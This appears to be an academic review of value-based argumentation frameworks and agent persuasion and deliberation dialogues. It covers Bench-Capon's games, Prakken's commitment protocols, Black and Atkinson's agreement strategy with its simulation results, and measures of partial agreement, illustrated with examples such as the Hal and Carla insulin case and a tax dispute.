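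This standard is demanding because it assumes that the challenger will adopt whatever ordering avoids defeat. A challenger who sincerely ranks property above life has to accept A even though A is not objectively acceptable, so the defender can persuade this person without an argument that would convince everyone.

Sometimes the defender has to use an argument they reject. In the earlier four-argument version of the case, which leaves out E and F, a defender who ranks life first accepts A and D but rejects C. B's attack on A fails for this defender, but a challenger who ranks property first needs an answer to it, and C is the only one available. Bench-Capon argues that offering C need not be insincere, because the defender independently believes the claim. This justifies arguing for A, but the defender is still giving C as a reason while believing that D defeats it. They can avoid misleading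 the challenger by presenting C as a reason for someone who puts property first.

### Can the challenger bluff?

The game does not ensure that challengers hold the preferences they declare. A challenger who privately ranks property above life, and so should accept A, can avoid defeat by claiming the opposite ranking. Prakken (2006) points out in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* that commitments are public positions and need not match beliefs. For example, a defendant may maintain their innocence in court while knowing they are guilty.

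If the challenger may bluff about its value ordering, its win shows an observer that some ordering defeats the claim, but not whether the challenger holds that ordering. If the defender wins against a challenger who plays well, no ordering would have defeated the claim, whether or not the challenger was honest.

One could require challengers to declare only preferences they hold. Some of the systems in Prakken's review similarly let agents assert only what their own beliefs support. But the other party can't see those beliefs, so it can't tell whether a move is legal. A designer can build such a rule into software agents, but can only ask people to be honest.

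The objection also depends on the challenger having a settled ordering to lie about. Bench-Capon and colleagues follow Searle in holding that people usually form such preferences while deciding what to do. A challenger who had never weighed life against property may realise, on hearing C, that no payment would make up for the risk to Carla. The game does not distinguish this person from someone who invents a preference to avoid losing.

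### Using one claim to win another

A challenger risks little by adopting a convenient preference if they have nothing else to defend, but risks more if they also have a claim of their own. Suppose the defender wants to establish A, that Hal was justified, and the challenger wants to establish C, that compensation puts matters right. D attacks C, and within this framework the challenger can protect C only by ranking property above life.

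With that preference, the challenger can no longer rank life above property to stop C from defeating F, so C defeats both F and B, and A is accepted. The challenger has to accept A to keep C. The defender likewise has to accept C to keep A, because A is acceptable only under an ordering that also supports C. Bench-Capon calls this mutual persuasion. The parties agree on A, C and E, although neither A nor C is objectively acceptable.

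The defender can first raise a less controversial question, such as whether Hal should pay, and let the challenger commit to a preference in answering it. The defender then shows that the same preference supports the more controversial claim. Bench-Capon thinks this tactic is quite common in real disputes, but he only illustrates it with an example and doesn't test how often people use it or how well it works.

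The challenger can escape by giving up C. They may care more about rejecting A than about securing compensation, and if they give up C before committing to a preference, they are free to rank life first. In an ordinary conversation they could also withdraw a preference they had already declared, which Bench-Capon's game doesn't allow. The tactic then shows only that the challenger can't both accept C and reject A.

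The tactic gives the defender no leverage if the challenger's claim is objectively acceptable. A challenger who wants only to establish E can do so under either ordering, so they never have to reveal a preference. The tactic is also useless to a defender who rejects the challenger's claim. Christie, who thought Hal need not pay, couldn't use C to establish A without abandoning his own view.

The challenger may also defend C by answering D, which infers that a richer Hal should owe nothing because a poor Hal would owe nothing. The challenger could reply that a richer Hal can pay without risking his life. If the parties accept this as a fact that defeats D, C survives under either ordering. The challenger can then rank life first, keep C, and use F to reject A. Most people who think that Hal should pay would probably give this reply before claiming that property matters more than life. Agreement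 is forced in Bench-Capon's example only because the framework omits this reply.

Bench-Capon did not write full rules for a game with several claims. Such rules would have to let players declare preferences in support of their own claims, which the single-claim game forbids. A later game by Bench-Capon and colleagues lets one player, the proponent, do this. The proponent divides the arguments into those they want to accept, those they are willing to accept (the optional arguments), and those they reject. An opponent then points out conflicts and unanswered objections, and the proponent tries to deal with them by adding optional arguments or declaring preferences.

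The proponent first tries to answer an objection with an optional argument that needs no new preference. If none is available, they declare a preference that cancels the objection. If that fails too, they combine a new argument with new preferences. They follow this order to keep as many later replies open as possible, because each preference restricts their other attacks. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that the proponent can win exactly when some value ordering allows them to accept all the desired arguments and defend them with the optional ones.

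Suppose the proponent wants to hold both A and D, which would mean Hal was justified and owes nothing. If the listener ranks life above property, B's attack on A fails, but F also attacks A, and C can no longer defeat F. If the listener ranks property above life, C can defend A, but E defeats D, and A's attack on E fails. Neither ordering supports both claims, so the proponent has to give one up or find a new argument.

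### Prakken's protocol

In Bench-Capon's game, all the arguments are available from the start and the players choose among them. Prakken's review describes a more general kind of persuasion dialogue, in which the parties make claims, ask for reasons and build their arguments as they go. Each party has a public record of commitments. The most common moves are these:

| Move | Meaning | Typical replies | Change to the speaker's commitments |
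|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | Asserts p | why p, claim not-p, concede p | Adds p |
| why p | Asks for a reason to believe p | p since S, retract p | None |
| p since S | Gives S as the reason for p | Question or concede any part of S | Adds S, and in some systems p |
| concede p | Admits p | None | Adds p |
| retract p | Withdraws p | None | Removes p |

Prakken illustrates persuasion dialogues with a conversation about a car. Paul claims that his car is safe, Olga asks why, and he says that it has an airbag. She concedes this but claims that the car is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that the reports exist but answers that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga doesn't reply to this but gives a different reason, that the car has a very high maximum speed, and Paul retracts his claim.

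At the end, both are committed to the claims that the car has an airbag and that the newspaper reports exist. Paul is still committed to the claim that newspapers are unreliable, and he never conceded anything about the maximum speed. The record therefore shows what the parties agree on, even though they began by disagreeing about the conclusion. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the dialogue ends when the challenger concedes the main claim or the defender retracts it. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used a version of these rules for debates between people and language models.

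Commitments can also force agreement through logic instead of a value ordering. In a system by Walton and Krabbe, a party whose commitments imply the opponent's claim has to concede the claim or retract one of those commitments. In Prakken's example of such a dialogue, a player in this position retracts an earlier concession. A challenger who gives up C to avoid accepting A makes a similar move.

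### What each approach can express

Prakken's moves let the parties introduce new information, question a single premise, accept part of an argument, or change their minds, as people do in ordinary argument. Bench-Capon's game leaves these moves out. Its defender can't ask why Carla would be in danger, for example, and can only choose another argument from the framework.

But these moves alone don't show why a challenger might concede every premise and still reject the conclusion. In the tax dispute, each side could concede that the other's policy would have its intended effect and that both equality and enterprise are worth promoting. Neither would have to retract anything. The record would show that they still disagree about taxes, but not that the disagreement comes from their ranking of the two values. In Bench-Capon's game, the challenger has to state that ranking to resist the claim,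 and then apply it to every other attack involving the same two values.

Prakken's own framework can represent preferences differently. In one version, a player can argue that one rule takes priority over another, and the opponent can question or attack the reasons for this. A supporter of the tax rise could argue that a rule favouring equality should prevail, but would have to defend that view if challenged. By contrast, Bench-Capon's challenger needs no reason for playing VALUE, and the defender has no move for requesting one. However, a priority between two rules does not extend to other rules that promote the same values, so the speaker could favour equality in one dispute and enterprise in the next.

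A stubborn challenger can cause trouble in either approach. In Bench-Capon's game, the challenger chooses whatever ordering defeats the claim, and in Prakken's framework, they can avoid losing by asking "why?" about each new premise. Prakken suggests that the parties could agree beforehand on facts that nobody may dispute. A third party could also require the challenger to argue against a premise instead of just questioning it. These rules limit the questioning, but they don't settle a disagreement about values.

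Some systems combine value orderings with recorded commitments. In *A dialectics system in which argumentative agents play and arbitrate to reach an agreement* (2005), Morge gives each agent a fixed value ordering and lets it assert, question, challenge, concede and withdraw claims. An agent may concede a claim only if it has an argument that does not rest entirely on what others have said. If the two players still disagree, a third agent decides between them based on how competent it considers each of them. This guarantees a decision, but the losing player may remain unpersuaded.

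In *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion* (2011), Riley, Atkinson and colleagues apply the value ordering only after the dialogue ends. Their agents cooperate towards a shared goal and put forward all the relevant arguments they have. The system then applies a value ordering to the combined arguments and recommends an action. If several actions are acceptable, the agent that opened the dialogue chooses. No agent can invent a preference during the discussion to protect a weak position. But the agents can't tailor their arguments to a listener's declared preferences, and they may spend time on arguments that the final ordering makes irrelevant.

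## How can two agents agree on an action for different reasons?

In Bench-Capon's game, whether a claim stands depends on the challenger's value ordering, and Riley and colleagues' system applies a single ordering to all the arguments the agents have shared. But people often agree on an action without adopting each other's priorities or sharing everything they know. For example, two colleagues may choose a restaurant because one likes that it is close and the other likes that it is cheap.

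In *Agreeing what to do*, Black and Atkinson (2010) designed a deliberation dialogue in which two agents can agree on an action for different reasons, and developed it further in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (2011). The agents share a goal and have to choose an action that achieves it, but each has its own value ordering and private arguments. They don't mislead each other and both want to agree, but each also wants an outcome that suits its own ordering. Black and Atkinson assume that any dispute about the facts has already been settled, so the agents argue only about what to do.

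### Arguments for and against an action

Each argument has four parts: an action, the goal, a value, and a sign that marks the argument as for or against. An argument for an action gives the value that the action would promote in achieving the goal, and an argument against it gives a value that the action would demote. Three rules determine the attacks:

- An argument against an action attacks every argument for that action.
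- Arguments for different actions attack each other.
- Arguments for the same action attack each other if they rest on different values.

An objection attacks a proposal, but the proposal does not attack the objection. As in Bench-Capon's model, the objection succeeds unless the agent ranks the proposal's value above the objection's. But when two proposals attack each other, an attack succeeds only if the agent ranks the attacker's value strictly higher. If two restaurants are both cheap, the arguments from cost don't defeat each other, and an agent who cares most about cost can accept either restaurant.

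*Arguing from similar positions* (Murphy, Black and Luck, 2016) illustrates the rules with a trip to the park. One argument favours cycling because it promotes personal well-being, another favours driving because it saves time, and a third opposes driving because it harms the environment. For someone who ranks the environment first, time second and well-being third, the environmental objection defeats the argument for driving. Only the argument for cycling is left, so this person cycles. Someone who ranks time first, well-being second and the environment third chooses to drive, while still accepting that driving harms the environment.

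To work out its position, an agent can first discard every proposal for an action if there is an objection to that action based on a value the agent ranks at least as high as the proposal's. From the remaining proposals, it keeps those with the highest-ranked value, which Black and Atkinson call the winning value. They call an action agreeable if the agent accepts at least one argument for it. The winning value need not be the agent's top value. The cyclist's winning value is well-being, which the cyclist ranks last, because no proposal based on a higher-ranked value remains.

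Black and Atkinson have two arguments for the same action attack each other because the arguments give competing reasons for it, and an agent may accept one reason but not the other. The reason an agent accepts also reveals something about its value ordering. Their model, like Bench-Capon's, has no way of adding up several reasons for an action.

### Moves and strategy

The agents take turns and have four moves:

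- OPEN starts a dialogue about how to achieve the goal.
- ASSERT puts forward an argument for or against an action.
- AGREE accepts an action.
- CLOSE signals that the agent wants to end the dialogue.

The dialogue succeeds when the agents agree to the same action in consecutive moves, and fails when they play CLOSE in consecutive moves. The agents may not repeat an argument. An agent may agree to an action only if the other agent has proposed it or has just agreed to it. If an agent's offer to agree is not accepted, that agent must put forward a new argument before repeating the offer.

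These rules leave each agent many possible moves, so Black and Atkinson add a strategy. On each turn, an agent takes the first of these options that is available:

1. Agree to an action that it finds agreeable.
2. Propose an action that it finds agreeable, by giving an argument for it.
3. Object to an action that someone has proposed and that it does not find agreeable.
4. Close.

Before each move, the agent uses its own arguments and those it has heard to work out which actions are agreeable. A new argument can therefore change whether an action is agreeable.

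Black and Atkinson's main example concerns two agents choosing between an Italian and a Chinese restaurant.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value ordering, highest first | Distance, agent 1's enjoyment, cost, agent 2's enjoyment | Cost, agent 2's enjoyment, agent 1's enjoyment, distance |
| Reasons for the Italian restaurant | Distance, cost, agent 1's enjoyment | None |
| Reasons against the Italian restaurant | None | Agent 2's enjoyment |
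| Reasons for the Chinese restaurant | None | Cost, agent 2's enjoyment |
| Reasons against the Chinese restaurant | Agent 1's enjoyment | None |

The dialogue runs as follows:

1. Agent 1 opens.
2. Agent 2 proposes the Chinese restaurant because it is cheap.
3. Agent 1 would not enjoy Chinese food and ranks its own enjoyment above cost, so it rejects this argument. It prefers the Italian restaurant because it is close, but it proposes it on the ground that it is cheap.
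4. Agent 2 would not enjoy Italian food, but it ranks cost higher. Both restaurants now promote its top value, so it finds both agreeable. Agreeing comes first in the strategy, so it agrees to the Italian one.
5. Agent 1 agrees too.

Agent 1 agrees because of the distance and agent 2 because of the cost, and neither needs to know the other's value ordering. Agent 1 persuaded agent 2 by citing the cost, which was not its own reason for agreeing. The strategy allows this because an agent must find the action agreeable but need not accept every argument it gives for it. If agent 1 had mentioned the distance instead, agent 2's dislike of Italian food would have defeated that argument, and the dialogue would have taken longer. In the 2010 version, an agent may choose among its arguments at random, while in the 2011 version it chooses based on its estimate of the listener's winning value.

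### What the strategy guarantees

Black and Atkinson prove three results about dialogues in which both agents follow the strategy:

- Every dialogue ends.
- If it ends in agreement, both agents find the chosen action agreeable at that point.
- If both agents find some action agreeable when the dialogue ends, it ends in agreement.

The dialogue has to end because the agents have a finite number of arguments and may not repeat them. The second result follows directly from the strategy, which lets agents agree only to actions they find agreeable.

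The third result is that a dialogue cannot fail if both agents find the same action agreeable at the end. Suppose one did. An agent closes only after it has put forward all its arguments for the actions it finds agreeable, so at least one agent must have proposed this action. The agent that heard the proposal would then have agreed before closing, as the strategy requires, unless the protocol prevented it. The protocol would have done so only if that agent had already offered to agree and had added no argument since. In that case the proposer had learned nothing new since the offer, so it must already have found the action agreeable and would have accepted.

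There may still be no action that both agents can accept. In the tax dispute, if each side has only its own argument and ranks the value behind it higher, each rejects the other's proposal and both then close the dialogue.

A dialogue can also fail even when the agents would agree if they pooled their arguments. Black and Atkinson give an example in letters, which could stand for two housemates deciding whether to get a dog. Ann ranks company first, then tidiness, security and exercise. Ben ranks exercise first, then tidiness, security and company. Ann knows a dog would get them exercising and would make a mess. Ben knows it would be good company and would deter burglars.

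Ben finds the dog agreeable and may use either of his arguments. If he mentions burglars, Ann rejects the proposal and objects that the dog would make a mess, because she ranks tidiness above both security and exercise. Ben ranks tidiness above security and company, so he no longer wants the dog either, and both close the dialogue. Ann could have won Ben back by mentioning exercise, but under the strategy, agents argue only for actions they find agreeable. Ben could have won Ann over by mentioning company at the start, but once he has heard about the mess, he has no reason to propose the dog again.

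In the 2011 paper, Black and Atkinson narrow down when this can happen. When both agents would accept an action if they pooled their arguments, and at least one still finds it agreeable at the end, the dialogue ends in agreement, though perhaps on a different action. In the dog example, neither agent still finds such an action agreeable.

### An agreement that neither would accept with full information

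The second guarantee covers only what the agents know when they agree. Black and Atkinson show how weak this guarantee can be with an example that has two actions, a1 and a2, and four values, v1 to v4. We can think of the actions as renting one of two flats, and the values as quiet (v1), low rent (v2), space (v3) and light (v4).

| | Agent 1 (Ann) | Agent 2 (Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Value ordering, highest first | Light (v4), space (v3), low rent (v2), quiet (v1) | Quiet (v1), space (v3), low rent (v2), light (v4) |
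| Argument for an action | a1 has a low rent (v2) | a2 is spacious (v3) |
| Argument against an action | a2 is noisy (v1) | a2 is dark (v4) |

Suppose Ann opens the dialogue. Ben knows a2 is dark, but he cares least about light, so he proposes a2 for its space. Ann knows a2 is noisy, but she cares least about quiet. She ranks space above low rent, so she now prefers a2 to a1, and they both agree to take a2. If Ben opens instead, Ann proposes a1 for its low rent, Ben answers with the space in a2, and they again settle on a2.

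If they had pooled their arguments, Ann would have learned that a2 is dark and rejected it, because she ranks light first, above space. Ben, who cares most about quiet, would have learned that it is noisy and rejected it too. The only remaining argument for either flat would have been the low rent of a1, so both would have accepted a1. In the dialogue, they instead agree on a2.

Each agent withheld the objection that the other would have found decisive, though neither meant to deceive. The protocol allowed them to mention the noise and the darkness, but the strategy has agents object only to actions they do not find agreeable, and each found a2 agreeable despite the objection they knew about. A strategy that had agents disclose drawbacks they consider minor before agreeing would have prevented this mistake but made dialogues longer.

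Black and Atkinson conclude that their strategy is unsuitable if the agents need the best outcome given their combined knowledge, but may be good enough if they only need to agree. A quick agreement is usually worth the risk of missing a better option when the agents are choosing a restaurant, but probably not when the choice is costly to reverse, such as signing a lease.

Groups of people make a similar mistake. Psychologists study it with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member of a group knows different facts about the options. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reviews this research and reports that groups tend to discuss the facts everyone already has. People are also more likely to mention information that favours the option their own facts led them to prefer. The groups often fail because nobody mentions the relevant facts, even though at least one member knows them. *Systematic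 Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts these tasks to language models, comparing groups whose members each hold some of the facts with a single model that holds them all.

Hidden profile tasks usually have a correct answer, whereas one flat is better for Ann and Ben only by their own value orderings. The reason for the silence also differs. Ann needn't be biased towards a2 to leave out the noise, since she may assume that Ben cares as little about it as she does.

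### Arguing compared with not arguing

The flat example shows that bad agreements are possible. To study how common they are, Black and Bentley (2011) simulated 1.8 million randomly generated disputes in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*.

The experiments varied the number of actions and the number of values, each from two to ten in steps of two. Any action could promote any value, demote it, or do both, so two actions and two values allow eight different arguments, and ten of each allow 200. For every possible number of arguments from two upwards, the program drew 1,000 random sets. It gave each agent half of the arguments in each set, with no overlap, and a random value ordering.

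Black and Bentley compared the dialogue with a simple way of finding a consensus without argument. Each agent lists the actions it finds agreeable at the start, and any action on both lists counts as a consensus. They then scored the outcome of each method by whether the agents would still find the action agreeable if they knew all the arguments:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Both agents would find the action agreeable | 3 |
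| Only one would | 2 |
| Neither would | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 |

On this scale, the agreement on the Italian restaurant scores 3 and the agreement on the dark, noisy flat scores 1.

Without arguing, the agents failed to reach a consensus more than half the time. Under the most favourable settings, 90% of dialogues ended in agreement. Whenever the agents had a consensus at the start, the dialogue succeeded. Black and Bentley suspect this is always true but have not proved it.

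Consensus gave the better outcome in fewer than 3% of runs. The dialogue's advantage was smallest with only two actions, where the two methods tied more often than the dialogue won. A designer might prefer the simpler consensus method in that case, since dialogues take more computation. The number of moves grew exponentially with the number of arguments, although the growth was closer to linear when there were many values.

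The scoring favours the dialogue in two ways. If the agents had several actions in common at the start, Black and Bentley gave consensus the score of the worst one, because consensus offers no way to choose among them. They also scored any agreement above no agreement, which rewards the method that produces agreement more often. On their scale, Ann and Ben do better to rent the dark, noisy flat than to keep looking. But even when only agreements are counted, a larger share of the dialogue's agreements scored 3, so its advantage does not come only from producing more of them.

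The comparison also shows only that exchanging some arguments is better than exchanging none, not that this strategy is better than voting or than sharing every argument before choosing. Black and Bentley planned to compare it with more sophisticated methods of group choice.

### When more arguments make agreements worse

The quality of agreements depended mainly on what share of all possible arguments the two agents held between them. When they held more than about 80%, agreements that neither agent would accept with full information outnumbered those that only one would accept. With only two values, the threshold was about 95%. Black and Bentley conclude that an agreement reached above these thresholds is likely to suit neither agent.

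Murphy and colleagues explain that an agent that knows every possible argument finds no action agreeable. For each argument that an action promotes a value, the agent also knows one that the action demotes the same value, and this objection always succeeds because it has the same value as the proposal. In Black and Bentley's simulation, each agent started with only half of the arguments, so the two could agree before they had heard the rest. But when all the possible arguments were present, any such agreement had to score 1, because no action would have remained agreeable once the agents had shared every argument.

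Agreement in these conditions depends on what the agents have not yet told each other. With at least four actions and four values, dialogues ended in agreement most often when about 75% of the possible arguments were present, just below the level at which quality deteriorated. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the agreements are good.

### Why similar agents agree less often

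In Black and Bentley's simulation, the agents started with no arguments in common. Real participants usually share some knowledge, which might help them agree. Murphy and colleagues tested this by giving each agent a proportion of the other's arguments before the dialogue began. They varied the overlap in eleven steps, from no shared arguments to identical sets, and by their count ran about 5.5 million dialogues.

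The more arguments the agents shared at the start, the less often they agreed. With ten actions and ten values, the correlation between this overlap and the average success rate was −0.96. The trend appeared in every combination of actions and values except two actions with two values. The success rates for no overlap and full overlap differed by less than 15 percentage points with two values and by nearly 50 with ten.

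If two agents start with identical arguments, neither can tell the other anything new, so the actions each finds agreeable never change. If they have no agreeable action in common at the start, they never will. When they start with different arguments, each assertion tells the listener something new and may change which actions the listener finds agreeable. To reach agreement, the agents need to find the same action agreeable at only one point in the dialogue, and each change gives them another chance to do so.

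The correlation probably overstates the effect of overlap. Without overlap, each agent can start with at most half of the possible arguments, while with full overlap each can start with all of them. The averages for high overlap therefore include agents that know so many objections that they find nothing agreeable. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents with more overlap also did worse when Murphy and colleagues compared dialogues in which the agents started with the same number of arguments each.

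Murphy and colleagues recorded only whether the agents agreed and did not score the agreements. Agents with identical arguments already know everything that either could say. If they agree on an action, both find it agreeable with full information, so it would score 3 on Black and Bentley's scale. Ann and Ben would not have taken the dark, noisy flat if both had known all four arguments. Agents with the same information may agree less often, but their agreements don't depend on either agent being unaware of an objection.

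The experiment also varied only the arguments the agents shared, not how similarly they ranked values. Murphy and colleagues think it reasonable to expect agents with similar orderings to agree more often, but they did not test this. Their result concerns agents who have the same information and may rank values quite differently, so it doesn't mean that like-minded people find it harder to agree.

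### What random disputes cannot show

Testing so many combinations is possible only because a program can generate disputes quickly. Kok, Meyer and colleagues warn in *A Methodology for the Generation of Multi-Agent Argumentation Dialogue Scenarios* that the choice of scenarios directly affects the results of such experiments, and that few researchers have studied how to generate meaningful ones.

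Black and Bentley ask whether real disputes ever contain more than 75% of the possible arguments, and whether objections are as common as arguments in favour. Murphy and colleagues consider the cases with very many arguments unrealistic. In those cases, there is often one argument that an action promotes a value and another that the same action demotes it. When three quarters of the possible arguments are present, roughly three quarters of them have such an opposite. People who disagreed about whether a flat is quiet would normally settle the question by going there to listen. The model assumes that the agents have resolved such disagreements before they start, but generating the arguments at random reintroduces them.

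Random allocation also breaks any link between what people value and what they know. Ann and Ben reach a bad agreement because each knows the fact that matters most to the other. In practice, someone who cares a lot about quiet would probably ask about noise before signing a lease. If people usually find out about the things they care about, bad agreements of this kind may be rarer than in the simulations. They may be more common where one party has expertise the other lacks, as when a doctor knows of a side effect and considers it minor, but it would matter greatly to the patient.

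Kok and colleagues propose more structured scenarios. They give each agent a role, such as a financial expert, with its own options and goals, and link the options to the goals with chains of reasoning. Before running a dialogue, they check whether the agents can justify their options and whether others can find objections. This makes the disputes more like real deliberation, though they are still invented.

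Records of real arguments would be a better test, but Murphy and colleagues identify three obstacles. The existing collections are small, they mostly cover legal and governmental debates, and someone has to translate each argument into a standard form, where that person's skill, knowledge and opinions may affect the result. The simulations can therefore show how the strategy behaves under given conditions, but not how often those conditions occur when people deliberate.

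## What can be done when the dialogue ends in disagreement?

Two agents can agree on an action for different reasons, but only if some action is acceptable to both. If none is, they can argue about how to order the values, settle for partial agreement, or combine their orderings into a single one for the group.

### Arguing about the ordering

In Bench-Capon's frameworks, an agent who ranks enterprise above equality needs no reason for doing so. Modgil, in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, starts from the observation that people often dispute preferences too. He extends Dung's framework so that an argument can attack an attack. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, illustrate the idea with two people discussing the weather in London:

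- A: It will be dry, because the BBC forecasts sunshine.
- B: It will be wet, because CNN forecasts rain. A and B attack each other.
- C: The BBC is more trustworthy than CNN. C attacks B's attack on A.
- C′: Statistics show that CNN is more accurate. C′ attacks A's attack on B.
- E: Statistics are a better basis for the comparison than instinct. E attacks C's attack on C′.

C and C′ contradict each other, so they also attack each other. Both forecasts are defensible without E. Adding E makes C's attack on C′ fail, so C′ defeats C, B defeats A, and both agents should expect rain.

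Value orderings fit the same structure. In the tax dispute, "equality outranks enterprise" becomes an argument that cancels the tax cutter's attack on the tax rise. The opposite ranking becomes an argument that cancels the reverse attack, and the two rankings attack each other. At a third level, an argument representing an agent's whole value ordering determines which ranking prevails. If this level contains only one ordering, the result is the same as in Bench-Capon's original framework.

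If the third level contains every possible ordering, each attacks all the others, and there is again one preferred extension per ordering. The disagreement has moved up two levels and is no closer to being resolved. The parties could add a fourth level and argue about which ordering is better, but the top level always works like Dung's framework, where two arguments that attack each other are equally defensible. The weather discussion ends only because nobody challenges E. Someone who trusted instinct over statistics could attack it, which would leave the discussion unresolved again.

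An argument for an ordering can therefore persuade the other party only if it rests on a premise they accept, which need not be a higher value. Suppose the tax cutter once supported free schooling paid for by a levy on business. The other side can ask why equality outranked enterprise then and not now. This puts pressure on the tax cutter to be consistent, but they can also become consistent by giving up their earlier view.

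The extended framework does improve the dialogue game. Modgil and Bench-Capon translate it back into an ordinary framework, in which "z defeats x" is itself an argument that a player can put forward and a preference can attack. Take the earlier cycle in which x promotes equality, y and z promote enterprise, x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x. Everyone has to accept x, yet in the game by Bench-Capon and colleagues where the proponent declares preferences, defending x means committing to an ordering. In the new game, the proponent can avoid this:

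1. The proponent claims x, and the opponent replies that z defeats x.
2. The proponent ranks equality above enterprise. The opponent's only answer is to rank enterprise above equality.
3. The proponent withdraws the preference and replies that y defeats z.
4. The opponent now needs x to defeat y, but has just ranked enterprise above equality, so x's attack on y fails.

The proponent wins without holding any value preference, while the opponent ends up holding one. But if a claim is acceptable only under some value orderings, the proponent has to commit to one of those orderings, and as Modgil and Bench-Capon note, the opponent need not agree with it.

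### Arguing about what a value means

People who seem to rank values differently may instead mean different things by them. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, give the example of two house buyers who both want a house that is fun to live in. One means a house in the city centre, near friends and restaurants, while the other means a house close to nature. Their discussion can't go any further if they can only say that moving to the centre promotes or demotes fun.

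Van der Weide and colleagues let agents break a value down into more specific considerations, until each one depends on something they can check, such as a house's neighbourhood, floor area or price. An opponent can then object that a consideration is missing or has the opposite effect on the value. For example, if an agent equates cost with the purchase price, an opponent can object that this leaves out heating and maintenance.

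In the tax dispute, one side might take equality to mean equal incomes and the other equal opportunities. Once they have said so, they can discuss which of these a tax rise would bring about, and some of the disagreement may disappear. This method cannot resolve any remaining difference in ranking, because it takes each agent's ranking as given.

The same paper drops the assumption that each argument promotes only one value. When one argument attacks another, the agent ignores the values they share. The attack fails only if the agent ranks one of the attacked argument's remaining values above all of the attacking argument's remaining values. Suppose the case for a tax rise promotes equality and health, and the case for a cut promotes enterprise and health. The agent ignores health and compares equality with enterprise, as before.

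Under this rule, lower-ranked values still can't add up to outweigh a higher-ranked one. If an agent ranks enterprise first, a case for a tax rise that doesn't promote enterprise can't defeat a case for a cut that does, no matter how many other values the case for the rise promotes. But if two arguments promote the same values and one also promotes an extra value, that argument wins, however little the agent cares about the extra value.

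The rule also doesn't account for how much the options differ. Van der Weide and colleagues acknowledge that if a buyer ranks cost above a central location, a suburban house that is one dollar cheaper beats a house downtown. They suggest measuring how far apart the options are. The buyer would then have to say how much money a central location is worth, which a ranking alone doesn't show.

### Measuring partial agreement

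Groups often act without agreeing on everything. Managers call it "disagree and commit" when people argue about a decision and then carry it out even if they opposed it. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) proposes ways to measure whether agents agree enough to do this.

The agents first choose a topic, which is the set of arguments they want to agree on. The similarity of two positions is the fraction of these arguments that both accept or both leave out. If they match on three arguments out of four, their similarity is 3/4. An agent's satisfaction with a proposed group position is its similarity to the agent's own position.

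The degree of minimal agreement is the highest level of satisfaction that a single group position can give every agent at least. The degrees of mean and median agreement are the highest values of the agents' mean and median satisfaction that any group position achieves.

Kampik and Nieves compute these for four abstract arguments, which could represent a larger version of the tax dispute:

- a (equality): Raise taxes.
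- b (enterprise): Cut taxes. a and b attack each other.
- c (health): Hospitals need the money that a cut would take away. c attacks b.
- d (thrift): Hospitals waste money, so they should not get it. d attacks c.

Each of three agents has ranked only one pair of values. The last column of the table gives each agent's satisfaction if the group adopts a and d.

| Agent | Preference | Accepts | Satisfaction with {a, d} |
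|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equality above enterprise | a, d | 1 |
| 2 | Enterprise above equality | b, d | 1/2 |
| 3 | Health above thrift | a, c, d | 3/4 |

No other group position scores higher on any of the three measures. The degree of minimal agreement is therefore 1/2, and the mean and median are both 3/4. Kampik and Nieves also measure how much a value contributes to the disagreement, by removing it from everyone's rankings and repeating the calculation. Removing enterprise raises minimal agreement to 3/4.

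The degree of minimal agreement can be 1/2 even when the parties disagree about everything. This happens in the original tax dispute, which has only one argument on each side, because the measure allows contradictory group positions. A group position that accepts both the rise and the cut would match each side on one argument out of two.

The scores also count every argument in the topic equally. In the version of Hal and Carla's case where Carla has plenty of insulin, the two orderings agree that Hal was justified but disagree on whether he has to pay. Minimal agreement is 5/7 if the topic is all seven arguments, but zero if the topic is only whether Hal has to pay.

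### Will a partial agreement last?

A group that commits to a decision will want to know whether new arguments could undo the agreement. Kampik and Nieves assume that new arguments leave the existing attacks and preferences unchanged. They prove that if every agent accepts the whole topic, full agreement lasts as long as no new argument defeats any argument in the agents' positions. A position that could defend itself before still can if it faces no new objections.

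For partial agreement, they derive a limit on how far the minimal degree can fall. The more topic arguments all the agents accept at the start, the smaller the possible fall. Adding arguments to the topic weakens this guarantee. But the derivation relies on a lemma that some group position always matches every agent on at least half of the topic, rounded down. The lemma holds for two or three agents but can fail for four or more.

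Suppose a group is considering two unrelated proposals, each facing one objection based on another value. Four agents could each hold a different one of the four possible views: accept both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Whatever position the group adopts, one agent disagrees with it on both proposals, so minimal agreement is zero.

A weaker guarantee holds. If all the agents accept three of the five arguments in a fixed topic, and no new argument defeats any argument in their positions, minimal agreement cannot fall below 3/5.

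New arguments can also increase agreement between agents. If it turns out that high earners would move their income abroad and leave the gap between rich and poor unchanged, both sides of the tax dispute have to reject the rise. Their agreement about the two proposals then goes from 1/2 to 1.

Kampik and Nieves also ran simulations with three agents, starting with up to ten random arguments and adding up to fifteen more. Median agreement changed least and minimal agreement most, and all the measures were less stable when the topic grew. Adding more arguments did not clearly cause larger changes. Kampik and Nieves conclude that "disagree and commit" may be workable, but that a group can't assume every member will stay as satisfied as before. They ran only 30 trials for each number of added arguments, gave every argument its own value, and assumed that agents do not act strategically.

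### Combining orderings or defeats

A group that has measured its disagreement still needs a way to decide what to do, so some dialogue systems end with a rule for choosing. In *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, by Kok, Meyer and colleagues, agents state preferences between proposals while they argue, and a function then selects one proposal or none.

*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* compares two ways for a group to reach a common view of the arguments. The agents can use a voting rule to combine their value orderings, then apply the resulting ordering. Or they can vote on each attack, which stands if enough of them think it succeeds. The second method lets agents keep their value orderings private.

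The paper's example is a panel of three experts deciding whether to ban diesel cars from a city:

- A (environment): Ban diesel cars.
- B (fairness): Artisans cannot afford to replace their cars. B attacks A.
- C (fairness): The city can subsidise electric cars for artisans. C attacks B.
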